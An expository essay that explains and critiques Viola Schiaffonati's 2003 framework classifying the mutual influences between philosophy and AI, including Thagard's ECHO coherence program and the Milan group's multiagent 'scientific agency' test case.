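# Viola Schiaffonati's early framework for the philosophy of artificial intelligence

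## What the philosophy of AI lacked in 2003

The philosophy of artificial intelligence deals with machines built to do things that seem to require intelligence. Its best-known questions are whether such machines can think and what would count as evidence that they do. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over these questions since the 1950s, when AI began as a discipline. Some philosophers have also used AI's programs and models to study problems of their own, such as how scientists make discoveries. It was less clear whether this work belonged to the philosophy of AI or was simply philosophy done with new tools.

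In *A Framework for the Foundation of the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Viola Schiaffonati responded to the disorder she saw in the field with a table of the ways in which philosophy and AI influence each other. She called the table the PAI framework (for "philosophy of AI"). She was then a doctoral student in the philosophy of science, and the journal *Minds and Machines* published her paper in a special issue on the philosophy of information, a field that the philosopher Luciano Floridi had recently proposed.

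### A philosopher in an engineering laboratory

Schiaffonati received her philosophy degree from the University of Milan in April 1999 and joined the Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory of the Politecnico di Milano the same year. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) dates her doctorate, from Genoa, to May 2004, some months after the paper came out. She is now a full professor of logic and philosophy of science at the Politecnico, according to her TU Wien profile page.

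Schiaffonati dedicated the paper to her teacher Marco Somalvico, who had died in November 2002. Somalvico founded the Milan laboratory in 1973 and had worked at Stanford with John McCarthy, a founder of AI. According to Politecnico di Milano's memorial page, *Somalvico Marco*, he became very fond of philosophy in his last years. In her obituary of him, *Nota su Marco Somalvico* (2003), Schiaffonati recalls that an old schoolmate had told her of a professor who could talk about engineering and philosophy at the same time. She went to one of his lectures, and soon afterwards he had her teach his engineering students a class on Aristotelian and Stoic logic. She went on to write her degree thesis and first articles and do her doctoral research in a small group with Somalvico and his former doctoral student Francesco Amigoni.

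The obituary also shows where the paper's main idea came from. Schiaffonati writes that the group's work led to a philosophy of AI with two sides, one concerned with what engineers gain from a philosophical perspective and the other with using AI to tackle philosophical problems such as creativity and scientific discovery. The laboratory was therefore already working in both directions before she made the distinction a basis for classification.

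### A label without an analysis

Schiaffonati complained that people used the name "philosophy of AI" for almost any contact between philosophy and AI, without first asking what each is and how they relate. She named two anthologies as significant, Margaret Boden's (1990) and Robert Cummins and John Pollock's (1991), but an anthology only collects papers. She wanted criteria that would show where a given paper belongs and why.

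She names two causes. One is a tendency to see philosophy's role in AI as merely historical, as the source of some of AI's problems and methods. The other is the habit of looking only at philosophy's influence on AI and never at AI's influence on philosophy. The historical view explains something, since people who think philosophy contributed to AI only in the past have little reason to look for exchanges still going on. The one-way habit is closer to a description of the problem than a cause, because it doesn't explain why philosophers had the habit.

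Schiaffonati relies heavily on Floridi's *What Is the Philosophy of Information?* (2002), which supplies some of the background. In 1978 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher working in AI, predicted that within a few years it would be fair to accuse philosophers ignorant of AI of professional incompetence. Floridi calls the prediction over-optimistic but far from unjustified, and describes the philosophy of AI of that period as a "premature paradigm". A discipline is premature in this sense if it tries to innovate in more than one of its topics, methods and theories at once, and so breaks too abruptly with the field it grew out of. Schiaffonati draws on this history to complain that AI had taken too large a part in the story of the "computer revolution", mostly as a striking new technology, and that information, the wider subject to which AI belongs, had dropped out of view.

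Schiaffonati wants to keep one idea from the older literature. In *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, McCarthy (1996) holds that AI and philosophy share more than a science usually shares with its own philosophy, because a program with human-level intelligence would need some philosophical attitudes built into it. It would need a concept of what knowledge is and how one gets it, and its designers would need a position on free will if the program is to reason about what it can and cannot do.

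The claim is narrower than it looks when quoted alone. McCarthy says that most AI work of the time required no philosophy, because the designer did the philosophy in advance and gave the program a restricted picture of the world. Mycin, for example, recommended treatments for bacterial infections but did not represent processes taking place in time. McCarthy expects the academic philosophy of AI to resemble the philosophy of physics or biology, and thinks it unlikely to affect AI research any more than the philosophy of science affects science. In *A Philosophical Encounter*, which Schiaffonati cites for AI's debts to philosophers, Sloman (1995) reports that most AI researchers regarded philosophy as irrelevant to their work. Schiaffonati therefore starts from a closeness between the subject matter of AI and philosophy, about which the people building the systems had no consensus.

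Schiaffonati accepts McCarthy's claim but thinks his reason is only one of several. She does not list the others at that point, but the rest of the paper adds AI's influence on philosophy. McCarthy later moved partly in the same direction. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), he notes that philosophers of a science often advise its practitioners on what they can and cannot do, and he partly reverses the custom by advising philosophers of mind. He argues that a philosophical theory is useful to AI only if it leaves human-level artificial systems possible and gives a basis for designing systems that have beliefs, reason and plan. He thus judges philosophical theories by AI's needs, whereas Schiaffonati was more interested in philosophers who use AI's models and programs in their own work.

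Schiaffonati anticipates an objection to her project. The philosopher of science Helen Longino had warned that looking for the foundations of a science invites reductionism, the forcing of varied work into a few basic terms. Schiaffonati replies that her framework is open to revision and that, if it is detailed enough, it should preserve the variety of the field. Whether it does can be judged only by applying her table to particular cases.

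### The first sorting

Before presenting her framework, Schiaffonati tries a simpler arrangement in three sets. "Foundational remarks" are the questions AI had to face at the start. Her examples are Alan Turing's 1950 paper on the nature of intelligence and John Searle's 1980 paper, which argues that running a program could never amount to understanding. "Central issues" are topics on which philosophy and AI currently meet, chiefly new theories of rationality. She includes Daniel Dennett's computational philosophy of mind and Paul Thagard's philosophy of science, which relies on computational models. "Remarkable consequences" are problems that arise once people use AI. She cites Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores on the interaction of humans and machines, and Terrell Ward Bynum on computer ethics.

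The arrangement roughly follows three stages: what came before AI could start, what is happening now, and what follows. Searle's paper appeared 24 years after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, AI's official beginning, so "preliminary" has to mean logically prior rather than earlier in time.

Schiaffonati gives up the arrangement for a different reason. She says that it brings out only philosophy's influence on AI and hides AI's influence on philosophy. Her own examples suggest that this is a little too strong, because the middle set includes Thagard, who used computational models to study scientific theories, and that is a case of AI influencing philosophy. But the arrangement doesn't mark the direction of influence. A philosopher who clarifies the idea of rationality for AI researchers would land in the same set as Thagard, even though the influence runs the opposite way.

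The one-way habit follows an established practice. The philosophy of a discipline normally examines that discipline's philosophical problems, but not its effects on philosophy. Schiaffonati cites the philosophy of science as an example, and she thinks this approach is too narrow for AI. It would include Searle's argument but leave out much of Thagard's work.

Schiaffonati also treats the philosophy of science as a branch of philosophy that AI can change. The field tries to explain how scientific knowledge develops, and AI offers new ways to do so. As evidence that the change had begun, she again cites Thagard, along with similar work in the philosophy of language. Her later test case, on cooperating machines in scientific discovery, also concerns AI's effect on the philosophy of science.

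Schiaffonati classes such work as philosophy of AI, though most people would class it as philosophy in general. Her reasons are that it derives from AI and that the existing literature already treats AI and philosophy as having a great deal in common. This may be only a change of label. Evolutionary theory and relativity also changed philosophy, and Floridi lists both among the outside forces that have pushed it to innovate, yet philosophers do not usually count every such effect as philosophy of biology or philosophy of physics. Her best reply would be that AI gives philosophers working tools as well as new ideas. They can run a program on a philosophical problem, and it is hard to think of anything in relativity that they could use in that way.

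### What she counted as AI

A framework for relating two disciplines needs an account of both, but Schiaffonati says much more about AI than about philosophy. She describes AI as a part of informatics (computer science) that uses a variety of methods to design systems whose information processing yields intelligent performance. She does not think a final definition is possible. The discipline expands as technical results arrive, and she treats this as part of its nature, though she suspects that the lack of a stable definition is one reason the philosophy of AI had no foundation.

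*Intelligenza artificiale*, an encyclopedia article that Schiaffonati wrote with Somalvico and Amigoni and published the same year, gives the fuller account. It defines AI as the study of the theories, methods and techniques for designing hardware and software that give a computer abilities which, to an ordinary observer, would seem to belong only to human intelligence. The definition comes from a 1987 work by Somalvico, so it is the laboratory's view more than hers. It also explains why the boundary of AI moves. Once machines commonly do something, observers stop regarding it as exclusively human, and it may then no longer count as AI.

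On this account, the aim of AI is to emulate human intelligence, not to simulate it. An emulating machine matches or exceeds human performance by its own mechanisms, which may differ from human ones. AI researchers have used both models that follow human methods and models that do not. The three authors see no reason in principle to prefer either, though they observe that the models used have often been the non-human kind. They call AI experimental in the modest sense that a system meets its objectives only when one can measure the desired performance. They also call it both a science and an engineering discipline, and Schiaffonati would weigh the two differently in her later work.

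The methods they list include logic, probabilistic reasoning, planning, machine learning, neural networks and genetic algorithms. They work through only state-space search in detail. It represents a problem as a quadruple P = (S, G, i, F), where S is the set of possible states, G a finite set of operators that turn one state into another, i the initial state and F the set of acceptable final states. A solution is a finite sequence of operators that leads from i to some member of F. A chess program explores the tree of moves and replies to a certain depth, finds the path to checkmate or to the most favourable position it reaches, and plays the first move on that path.

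In the process Somalvico and colleagues describe, a person starts with a felt need, which they call an intuitive problem, and represents it formally. The machine solves the represented problem, and a person then compares the solution with the original need. They liken this sequence to physics, where a physicist models a phenomenon, derives a law from the model, and uses the law to predict further phenomena. People do all of these steps in physics, but in AI a machine does the middle one, inference. Somalvico and colleagues reserved the first and last steps for people, at least within their own approach.

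### A place inside the philosophy of information

The encyclopedia article also explains "information machine", a term that Schiaffonati covers only briefly. Information here means models of reality that a machine can operate on. Computers and robots are both information machines, but a robot also perceives the world and acts on it. Somalvico and colleagues distinguish three things that can be done with information: executing algorithms, managing data and solving problems. AI studies the computers and robots that solve problems. This clarifies Schiaffonati's statement that AI is one part of informatics, and it suggests that the philosophy of AI belongs within a philosophy that deals with all kinds of information.

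Floridi had defined the philosophy of information as having two parts. The first investigates the nature and basic principles of information, including its dynamics, its uses and the sciences concerned with it. The second develops informational and computational methods and applies them to philosophical problems. By "dynamics" he means, among other things, how environments made of information are built and modelled, and Schiaffonati offers the analysis of information machines as one way to approach that topic. She treats the philosophy of AI as a narrower area within the philosophy of information. It mostly takes theories of information for granted and studies the intelligent handling of information and the philosophical problems that come with it.

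This placement is slightly at odds with her hope that the philosophy of AI will become an autonomous and mature discipline. According to Floridi, an autonomous new field needs a clear question of the form "what is the nature of X?" on which research can converge, must resist absorption by established fields, and must be rich enough to divide into subfields. "What is AI?" can meet the first condition even though the definition of AI keeps changing, because Floridi holds that such a question only marks out an area of research and does not settle what lies within it. Absorption is the more serious worry, since Floridi's account makes the philosophy of AI a forerunner of the philosophy of information.

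Schiaffonati adopts both halves of Floridi's definition almost unchanged. As a field, the philosophy of AI examines AI's basic principles and the questions about knowledge that AI raises; as a methodology, it applies concepts and tools derived from AI to other problems. These are the two rows of her table. Floridi cautions that the methodological half has a limit, since almost anything can be described in informational terms without being informational by nature. His test is to ask what it would be like for the thing not to have an informational nature. Schiaffonati does not take up this caution, which also applies to rewriting a theory of the mind as a program. The program may make the theory more exact, but it does not settle whether the mind itself works by computation.

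## The framework: six kinds of exchange between philosophy and AI

### Building the table

Schiaffonati separates philosophy's influence on AI from AI's influence on philosophy. Within each direction, she distinguishes a foundational level from a methodological level. These levels correspond to the field and the method in Floridi's definition.

She also divides philosophy's influence on AI, but not AI's influence on philosophy, into a historical and a conceptual level. The name "historical" is a little misleading, because this level covers whatever AI took from philosophy, however recently, and one of her examples dates from 1987. The conceptual level covers philosophical work on AI's own ideas. The result is a table with six cells, and she adds two more later in the paper.

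| | Philosophy → AI: historical level | Philosophy → AI: conceptual level | AI → philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundational level** | Communality of problems | Basic concepts of AI | Theory revision |
| **Methodological level** | Communality of tools | Critical role of philosophy | Paradigm implementation |

"Communality of problems" means that AI researchers took up questions philosophers had long discussed. One of Schiaffonati's examples is theories of reasoning and learning, for which she cites Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack. They asked how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to do, and proposed that it commit to plans and mostly consider options compatible with them. Her other example is the connection between knowledge and action, for which she cites the philosopher John Pollock.

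"Communality of tools" means that AI researchers use methods philosophers developed. Schiaffonati's example is the belief-desire-intention theory in Bratman's 1987 book, which treats an intention as a commitment that goes beyond what the agent believes and wants. AI researchers used the theory to design languages in which artificial agents communicate. For instance, a designer can define a message by the beliefs or intentions it should produce in the receiving agent.

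At the conceptual level, philosophers help specify the "basic concepts of AI". Schiaffonati cites McCarthy's work on the features an artefact must have before anyone should judge it intelligent. The "critical role of philosophy" is to evaluate notions already built into AI's methods, such as its theories of rationality. Her example is the "step-logic" of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin, Michael Miller and Donald Perlis. Ordinary logic determines what follows from a set of beliefs, however long the reasoning would take. Step-logic also tracks when the reasoner reaches each conclusion. Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis are all computer scientists, so the arrows in the table must show where the ideas came from, not the profession of the people using them.

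AI influences philosophy through "theory revision" when someone restates a philosophical theory in computational terms or as a program. Schiaffonati expects this to make philosophy more rigorous. Her example is the move from the old task of explaining the mind to investigating its mechanisms, capabilities and evolution from a "design stance". Her citation of Paul Churchland is not ideal, because his paper draws more on neurobiology than on AI.

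"Paradigm implementation" means using a working AI program to tackle a philosophical problem. Schiaffonati's example is Thagard's use of neural networks to judge how coherent scientific explanations are. She cites the title of his 1992 book, *Conceptual Revolutions*, with the date of an earlier article on the same program.

### Thagard's network at work

In *Explanatory coherence*, Thagard (1989) proposed a theory of how people accept and reject hypotheses, and a program, ECHO, that implements it. The theory has seven principles. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains and with any other hypotheses that help to explain it. Contradictory propositions "incohere", or resist holding together. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, though a scientist may still reject them. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out a later version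 that adds a principle of competition, under which two hypotheses that explain the same evidence incohere unless they have some explanatory connection.

His example of competition is the extinction of the dinosaurs. One hypothesis is that a meteorite struck the Earth, and another is that the sea level fell. Both could be true, but scientists treat them as rivals. Suppose the evidence is the extinction itself and the unusual amount of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks of the same age. The meteorite hypothesis explains both, while the sea-level hypothesis explains only the extinction.

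ECHO represents each of these four propositions by a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. It joins coherent units by excitatory links and incoherent units by inhibitory links. Thagard's default weights are 0.04 and −0.06. Both pieces of evidence also have an excitatory link to a special unit whose activation is always 1, and the other units start at 0. In each cycle the program computes every unit's net input, the sum of its neighbours' activations multiplied by the weights of the links:

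net_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i(t)

It then updates all the activations at once:

a_j(t+1) = 0.95 a_j(t) + net_j (1 − a_j(t)), if net_j > 0

a_j(t+1) = 0.95 a_j(t) + net_j (a_j(t) + 1), otherwise

The factor 0.95 makes activation decay by 5% per cycle unless new input replaces it. In the first cycle each piece of evidence receives 0.04. In the second, the meteorite hypothesis receives 0.04 × 0.04 from each of the two, which makes 0.0032, and the sea-level hypothesis receives half as much. With the default weights, the calculation continues as follows:

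| Cycle | Iridium | Extinction | Meteorite | Sea level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Settled | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.17 |

The sea-level hypothesis gains a little at first because it explains something. But as the meteorite hypothesis grows stronger, it inhibits its rival more, and the rival starts to fall after about 20 cycles. ECHO accepts propositions that end above zero and rejects those that end below, so it accepts the meteorite hypothesis and rejects the sea-level hypothesis.

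The outcome depends on the weights. If the inhibitory link had a weight of −0.02, the two hypotheses would settle at about 0.44 and 0.22, and ECHO would accept both. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) gives a more abstract account that makes the reason easier to see, treating each link as a constraint. Accepting both propositions or rejecting both satisfies a positive constraint, and accepting exactly one satisfies a negative constraint. The most coherent choice satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight, ignoring minus signs. With the default weights, rejecting only the sea-level hypothesis scores 0.22 out of a possible 0.26, and accepting everything scores 0.20. With the weaker inhibition, the scores are 0.18 and 0.20. The principles alone don't determine the default weights, which Thagard chose after running most of the major examples 1,000 times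 with different settings. He found that ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition.

### One program, two cells

ECHO counts as paradigm implementation because a working program helps to answer the philosophical question of what makes one scientific theory better than another. Thagard and his colleagues applied it to Lavoisier's case against the phlogiston theory of combustion and to Copernicus's case against Ptolemy. The Copernicus network has 143 propositions, far too many to compare by hand. Thagard also used it to assess the rival view that scientists should reason with probabilities. He calculated that a probabilistic network for the same case, of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed, would need 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could directly supply only 469. He concluded that probabilities may suit "Eternal Beings"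 but that the rest of us need explanatory coherence. The calculation adds figures to a philosophical argument about feasibility, though it doesn't show that scientists ought to reason as ECHO does.

Paradigm implementation needs a philosophical problem as well as an AI program, so using ECHO does not by itself make a study philosophical. Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision In Naive Physics*, used the same program and equations for a psychological study of how people change their minds while learning physics. One subject, "Pat", predicted that an object dropped by a walking man would fall straight down. She later gave up the prediction when she noticed that it conflicted with her belief that thrown objects follow a curve. In the simulation, the activation of the straight-down belief rose sharply and then fell below zero, roughly matching the rise and fall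 in Pat's confidence.

It is unclear whether ECHO also counts as theory revision. Thagard keeps his theory separate from his program, and one can state its seven principles without mentioning a computer. But one principle makes the acceptability of a proposition depend on its coherence with all the others, and he relies on the program to show how anyone could work that out. Thagard and Verbeurgt go further by deriving a general definition of coherence from the way such networks behave. They also describe five algorithms for computing coherence and prove that finding the most coherent choice is "NP-hard", which means that probably no efficient method works in every case.

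They then use the algorithms to answer an old objection to coherence theories of justification, that justification seems circular if a person accepts beliefs because they fit with one another. Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that the network evaluates all the beliefs simultaneously, not in a sequence that could form a circle. This shows that mutual support can be computed, though not that the beliefs a network accepts are true, which they treat as a separate problem. Restating the theory in computational terms also changes it, so Thagard's work belongs in both cells of the column.

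### Testing the case for the framework

Schiaffonati recommends her framework for bringing scattered work together, for including work that other classifications leave out, and for sorting by a criterion instead of just listing topics. One can set out her case as four premises:

1. The work people call philosophy of AI includes AI's influence on philosophy.
2. A classification of a field should include the work that people already count as part of it.
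3. Earlier classifications leave out AI's influence on philosophy.
4. The distinction between a field and a method gives a principled way to sort influence in both directions.

There is good evidence that the literature includes work in both directions, from philosophy to AI and from AI to philosophy. The two anthologies Schiaffonati cites as significant include Churchland's paper and a paper by Thagard on the dinosaur debate. It is less clear how much work goes in each direction. In *A Précis of Philosophy of Computing and Information Technology*, a summary of their longer survey, Brey and Søraker judge that most work in the wider field studies philosophical issues in computing, and that much less studies what computing implies for philosophy. They think the idea of a "computational turn" in philosophy may be an overstatement.

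The claim that a classification should follow existing usage is harder to accept, because Schiaffonati herself complains that people apply the label "philosophy of AI" too loosely. Floridi offers a stricter test for his own field, classifying a problem by what it is about rather than by how someone formulates it. If the same test applies to AI, Thagard's comparison of Copernicus and Ptolemy belongs to the philosophy of science, because it is about scientific theories. The question of whether ECHO's output is a good reason to accept a theory, given how much depends on the weights, would belong to the philosophy of AI, because it is about an AI method. This division seems better than Schiaffonati's. It counts using an AI tool on a philosophical problem as philosophy, and only assessing the tool as philosophy of AI. The table is still useful for tracing influence, but it covers more than one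 field.

Her claim about earlier classifications is fair for AI, but others had already recognised both directions for computing in general. Floridi gives his own definition and also quotes Terrell Ward Bynum and James Moor, who wrote in 1998 of philosophical inquiry that takes computing as a subject matter, a method or a model.

The criterion itself has more serious problems, because the foundational level means different things in the two directions. When philosophy influences AI, this level is about AI's problems and concepts. When AI influences philosophy, it is about theories of, say, the mind, restated in computational terms. AI is no longer the object of study there, and restating a theory as a program looks more like using a method. Schiaffonati even describes all of AI's influence on philosophy as the use of AI's methods and tools, which helps explain why ECHO fits both cells.

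The other cells aren't exclusive either. Bratman's theory of planning appears under both communality of problems and communality of tools. This overlap is a minor problem if the cells classify uses of a theory rather than authors or books, since AI researchers can share Bratman's question about limited agents and separately borrow his notion of intention. Pollock is a harder case. He wrote a program, OSCAR, to implement his general theory of rationality. Schiaffonati cites it as philosophy influencing AI, but it is at least as good an example of theory revision or paradigm implementation. She never says that each work must have only one place, but if a work can fall on both sides of her main division, placing it in the table requires a further judgment about which use of it matters.

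She doesn't explain why AI's influence on philosophy has no historical and conceptual levels. One likely reason is that AI was less than fifty years old, so philosophers had inherited little from it. Another is that she wanted to correct the view that philosophy's role in AI was merely historical, and there was no similar mistake to correct about AI's role in philosophy. Still, both missing levels could have had examples. Philosophy inherited a shared problem from AI when philosophers, including Dennett, took up the "frame problem", which arose in AI in 1969 as the technical difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every such fact. AI researchers can also criticise philosophical concepts, as McCarthy did when he told philosophers of mind what their theories would need to be useful to AI.

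### Longino's warning

Schiaffonati's reply to Longino is that a detailed and revisable framework would preserve the field's variety. This works well for disagreements between doctrines, because the framework's cells classify relations between philosophy and AI. Turing and Searle disagree about whether a machine could think, but both can belong under basic concepts of AI without anyone having to translate one view into the terms of the other.

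The six-cell framework is less successful at covering the range of topics. Schiaffonati's earlier three-set arrangement had a place for computer ethics and human-machine interaction, but the six cells have no obvious place for either. Computer ethics doesn't help to found AI or supply it with tools, and it doesn't apply AI's tools to philosophy. Someone could add a cell for it, as her reply allows, but the new framework is in this respect narrower than the one she rejected.

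### Other maps of the field

Brey and Søraker divide the field by subject matter into the philosophies of computing, computer science, AI, and the Internet and new media, with computer and information ethics as a fifth subfield. This gives ethics a clear place, and their section on AI also covers AI's social impact. They discuss computational philosophy in their introduction but don't make it one of the five, so work like Thagard's has no subfield of its own.

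Vincent Müller's more recent overview, *Philosophy of AI*, organizes the field by the components of an intelligent system. He thinks covering the famous debates and authors one by one would give only a fragmented picture. He leaves the ethics of AI to a separate chapter of the same handbook. He doesn't separate the two directions of influence between philosophy and AI, because he expects work on each component to improve our understanding of both AI and ourselves.

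Müller calls this approach "AI philosophy". He argues that concepts such as intelligence become less centred on humans once philosophers consider actual and possible AI systems alongside animals and people. AI influences philosophy here, but the influence is hard to place in Schiaffonati's table because a philosopher can revise the concept of intelligence by thinking about machines, without restating any theory as a program or running a program.

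## The test case: cooperating machines in scientific discovery

Schiaffonati tested her framework on scientific agencies, a kind of machine that her own laboratory was developing. A multiagent system consists of several programs or robots that interact. They may compete, as bidding programs do in an online auction, or cooperate. The Milan group used the word "agency" to mean a multiagent system whose members all cooperate on one global goal, not the capacity to act. A scientific agency is one that takes part in scientific discovery. Schiaffonati chose this case because she thought it showed philosophy and AI influencing each other in the same machine.

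### From Minsky's agents to Milan's

The term comes from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI. In *The Society of Mind* (1985), he proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, or agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Schiaffonati takes each agent to embody one way of modelling one phenomenon of intelligence. Intelligence involves many such phenomena, and each can be modelled in several reasonable ways, so a full description needs many agents together.

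The Milan engineers kept the idea of combining many models but wanted to build a machine that performs a task rather than to describe the mind. Their agents are computers or robots that can draw inferences. Each agent has two parts, which the engineers call semiagents. The operative semiagent performs the agent's own task and may differ from one agent to the next. The cooperative semiagent deals with the other agents and is the same in every agent.

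One agent might forecast the weather from physical equations while another looks for similar days in old records. Their operative parts have nothing in common, but each can ask the other for a forecast because they have the same cooperative part. Schiaffonati concludes from this design that different methods can coexist in an agency and that engineers can easily add or remove agents to suit the problem.

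Much of the difficulty lies in the cooperative part of the design. The two forecasters can exchange messages and still disagree about tomorrow's rain, so they need a way to resolve this. Schiaffonati writes that cooperation "harmonizes" the different methods but does not describe how. In support of flexibility, she observes that many cooperation mechanisms scale well to large numbers of agents, but this concerns the number of agents, not their variety.

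According to Amigoni's research page, the designer of such a machine selects the operative semiagents best suited to the task, then installs the cooperative ones using mobile code, software that can move between computers. Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Somalvico (1999) add in *Some Ethical Aspects of Agency Machines Based on Artificial Intelligence* that this process can be automatic once the user has formally stated a need. One person could then be both the designer and the user of an agency.

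### Assistant agencies

AI researchers had long written programs that look for scientific laws in data. Schiaffonati cites a 1987 book by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues as an example of the ambition to have machines make discoveries on their own. She was more interested in a later approach, "computer-supported scientific discovery", in which machines help scientists with tasks such as forming hypotheses. An assistant agency is a scientific agency in this supporting role. Scientists might use one because they have too much data to handle without it, or because they want to work faster. She also thinks a machine made of cooperating parts suits modern research, which is itself a social activity.

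Schiaffonati treats the assistant agency as an example of philosophy's influence on AI, although it is an AI tool for scientists, because of how it is designed. An engineer who wants agents to cooperate needs a coherent account of cooperation, interaction and coordination, and she holds that philosophers help to provide one by analysing these concepts. The distinctions matter in practice. Two robots that avoid bumping into each other coordinate their movements, even if they belong to rival companies. To cooperate, they must also share a goal, and the designer has to decide how much of its own task a robot should give up to help the other.

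The argument would be stronger with an example of a philosopher whose analysis changed the design of an agency, but Schiaffonati does not give one. She also assigns the case to both the foundational and the methodological level without saying which cells it belongs in. Clarifying what cooperation is seems to belong under basic concepts of AI, and criticising a particular cooperation mechanism under the critical role of philosophy.

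### Representational agencies

A representational agency holds the results of science. Schiaffonati bases it on the view that scientific discovery is the creation of adequate models of phenomena, citing Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) and Ronald Giere's *Explaining Science* (1988). Both philosophers treat a scientific theory mainly as a family of models, such as the idealized pendulum, and only secondarily as a set of statements. Van Fraassen requires only that a good model fit what people can observe, while Giere wants it to resemble the real system in the relevant respects, observable or not. Schiaffonati doesn't choose between these views and doesn't need to, because an agent can hold a model on either one.

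Schiaffonati distinguishes two forms of representation. In the descriptive form, the agents only store the models or serve as a metaphor for them, while in the operational form they use the models. For example, a descriptive agent for a pendulum might contain only an equation, but an operational one would calculate the swing and pass the result to another agent that models the clock the pendulum drives.

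Schiaffonati counts the descriptive form as theory revision, because it expresses models in roughly computational terms. She counts the operational form as paradigm implementation, because a working machine displays the models in its own architecture and mechanisms. The label "theory revision" needs interpretation, because theory revision restates a philosophical theory and a model of a pendulum is not one. The label fits better if the theory being restated is van Fraassen's and Giere's own. A representational agency would then be a computational version of their claim that scientific knowledge consists of related models.

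She also expects such machines to make philosophers' explanations of discovery more rigorous. This is doubtful for the descriptive form, which records what scientists found but not how they found it. A complete set of Kepler's final models of the planets would leave out the shapes he tried before the ellipse. The operational form includes a process, but a machine may reach a model by a different process from the scientist's.

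### Circular evolution

One physical agency could play both roles. Scientists would use it to obtain results, add some of those results to it as new agents, and use the enlarged agency to obtain more results. Schiaffonati calls this circular evolution and thinks it could go on endlessly. She gives no example, but an invented one shows how it might work.

Suppose biologists want to know why algae spread in some lakes and not in others.

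1. Their agency has one agent that collects measurements, another that fits equations to them, and a third that proposes which lake to sample next.
2. The biologists arrive at a model in which algae grow with the amount of phosphorus in the water. They put it into a new agent, so the agency now represents a result.
3. The new agent has the same cooperative semiagent as the others, so the planning agent can ask it for predictions. It proposes a lake where the phosphorus model and an older model based on temperature disagree.
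4. The lake turns out to have less algae than either model predicts, because it is full of water fleas that eat them. The biologists add an agent that models the fleas, and the next round starts with better tools.

The example depends on the operational form because the planning agent could not query a model that was only stored. It also shows a risk that Schiaffonati does not discuss. If the agent that collects measurements used the phosphorus model to discard implausible readings, it might discard those from the lake with the water fleas. Errors would then spread along with improvements, and the biologists would need an independent way to check the models.

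Schiaffonati argues that circular evolution shows a deeper integration of philosophy and AI than other topics do, because the assistant role corresponds to philosophy's influence on AI and the representational role to AI's influence on philosophy. But in her example, scientific models go around the loop. No philosopher learns anything about cooperation or discovery, and the concepts behind the agency's design don't change. The two influences can therefore be present in one machine without affecting each other. A loop between the disciplines would require more, such as philosophers learning from the agency that models conflict in ways their accounts of science had missed, and engineers redesigning its cooperative part in response.

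### The revised table

Schiaffonati introduces the test by promising to eliminate the "spurious separation" between the two directions of influence, but she keeps both directions and adds a column for work that combines them.

| | Philosophy → AI: historical level | Philosophy → AI: conceptual level | AI → philosophy | Philosophy and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundational level** | Communality of problems | Basic concepts of AI | Theory revision | Agency topics |
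| **Methodological level** | Communality of tools | Critical role of philosophy | Paradigm implementation | Agency methods |

"Agency topics" include AI's founding questions about intelligence, rationality and autonomy, as they arise for multiagent systems. They also include the descriptive representation of scientific models. "Agency methods" include the operational representation of models and philosophical tools for assessing multiagent systems, such as the analysis of cooperation and competition.

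According to Schiaffonati, the new cells are more than the union of the old ones. But she fills them largely with examples she has already placed elsewhere, since she had classed the two forms of representation as theory revision and paradigm implementation. The best candidate for something new is her remark that multiagent systems raise questions about the intelligence of a whole society of agents. A society might solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, which raises the question of whether the society itself is intelligent. But this question fits in the table's existing cell for questions about the basic concepts of AI.

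### How severe was the test?

The case came from Schiaffonati's own group, and she reports no working scientific agency. She notes that people had implemented agencies for other purposes, but that the technology was not yet fully developed for science, and she leaves the first prototypes to future work. She therefore tested the framework on a plan for a machine. The lack of a built machine matters little for the assistant role, where the philosophical analysis comes before the building, but it matters more for operational representation, which she defines as requiring a physical machine.

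A system of cooperating machines for scientific discovery would have been hard for anyone to build. Langley's later paper, *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, examines eight abilities that integrated discovery systems involve and still treats their full integration as a challenge for AI researchers.

It is also hard to see what result would have counted against the framework. Schiaffonati concluded that the framework was valid because the agency fitted the existing cells, and she added two more cells where she thought the agency went beyond them. She anticipates this objection, describing the framework as a structure of reference to be updated and improved with each specific case. The new labels mention agencies because she thought real integration had so far occurred only there, though she allows that more general labels may follow. This is a reasonable way to develop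 a classification, but it means the agency served more to build the framework than to test it.

Her own examples also cast doubt on the claim that only agencies integrate the two disciplines. Pollock's OSCAR and Thagard's ECHO each put a philosopher's theory into a working program. Both would fit in a column called "mutual influence". They would also have been better test cases, since they existed and neither came from Milan.

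### What the group built

The representational role is older than the framework. In 2000 Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Somalvico described one view in which discovery is fully rational, so machines should be able to carry it out, and an opposite view in which it is fully irrational, so machines cannot do any part of it. They proposed an intermediate approach in which a machine describes the results of discovery but does not have to make discoveries itself. They arranged the machine's agents on several levels to reflect how some phenomena are composed of others.

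In *Multiagent system based scientific discovery within information society* (2002), Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Somalvico used the name "scientific social agency" for a machine that both assists scientists and represents their results. They regarded developing it as a technical challenge that was still open. Amigoni and Schiaffonati presented the main results of this research in *The Multiagent Technology and Paradigm within Scientific Discovery* (2007).

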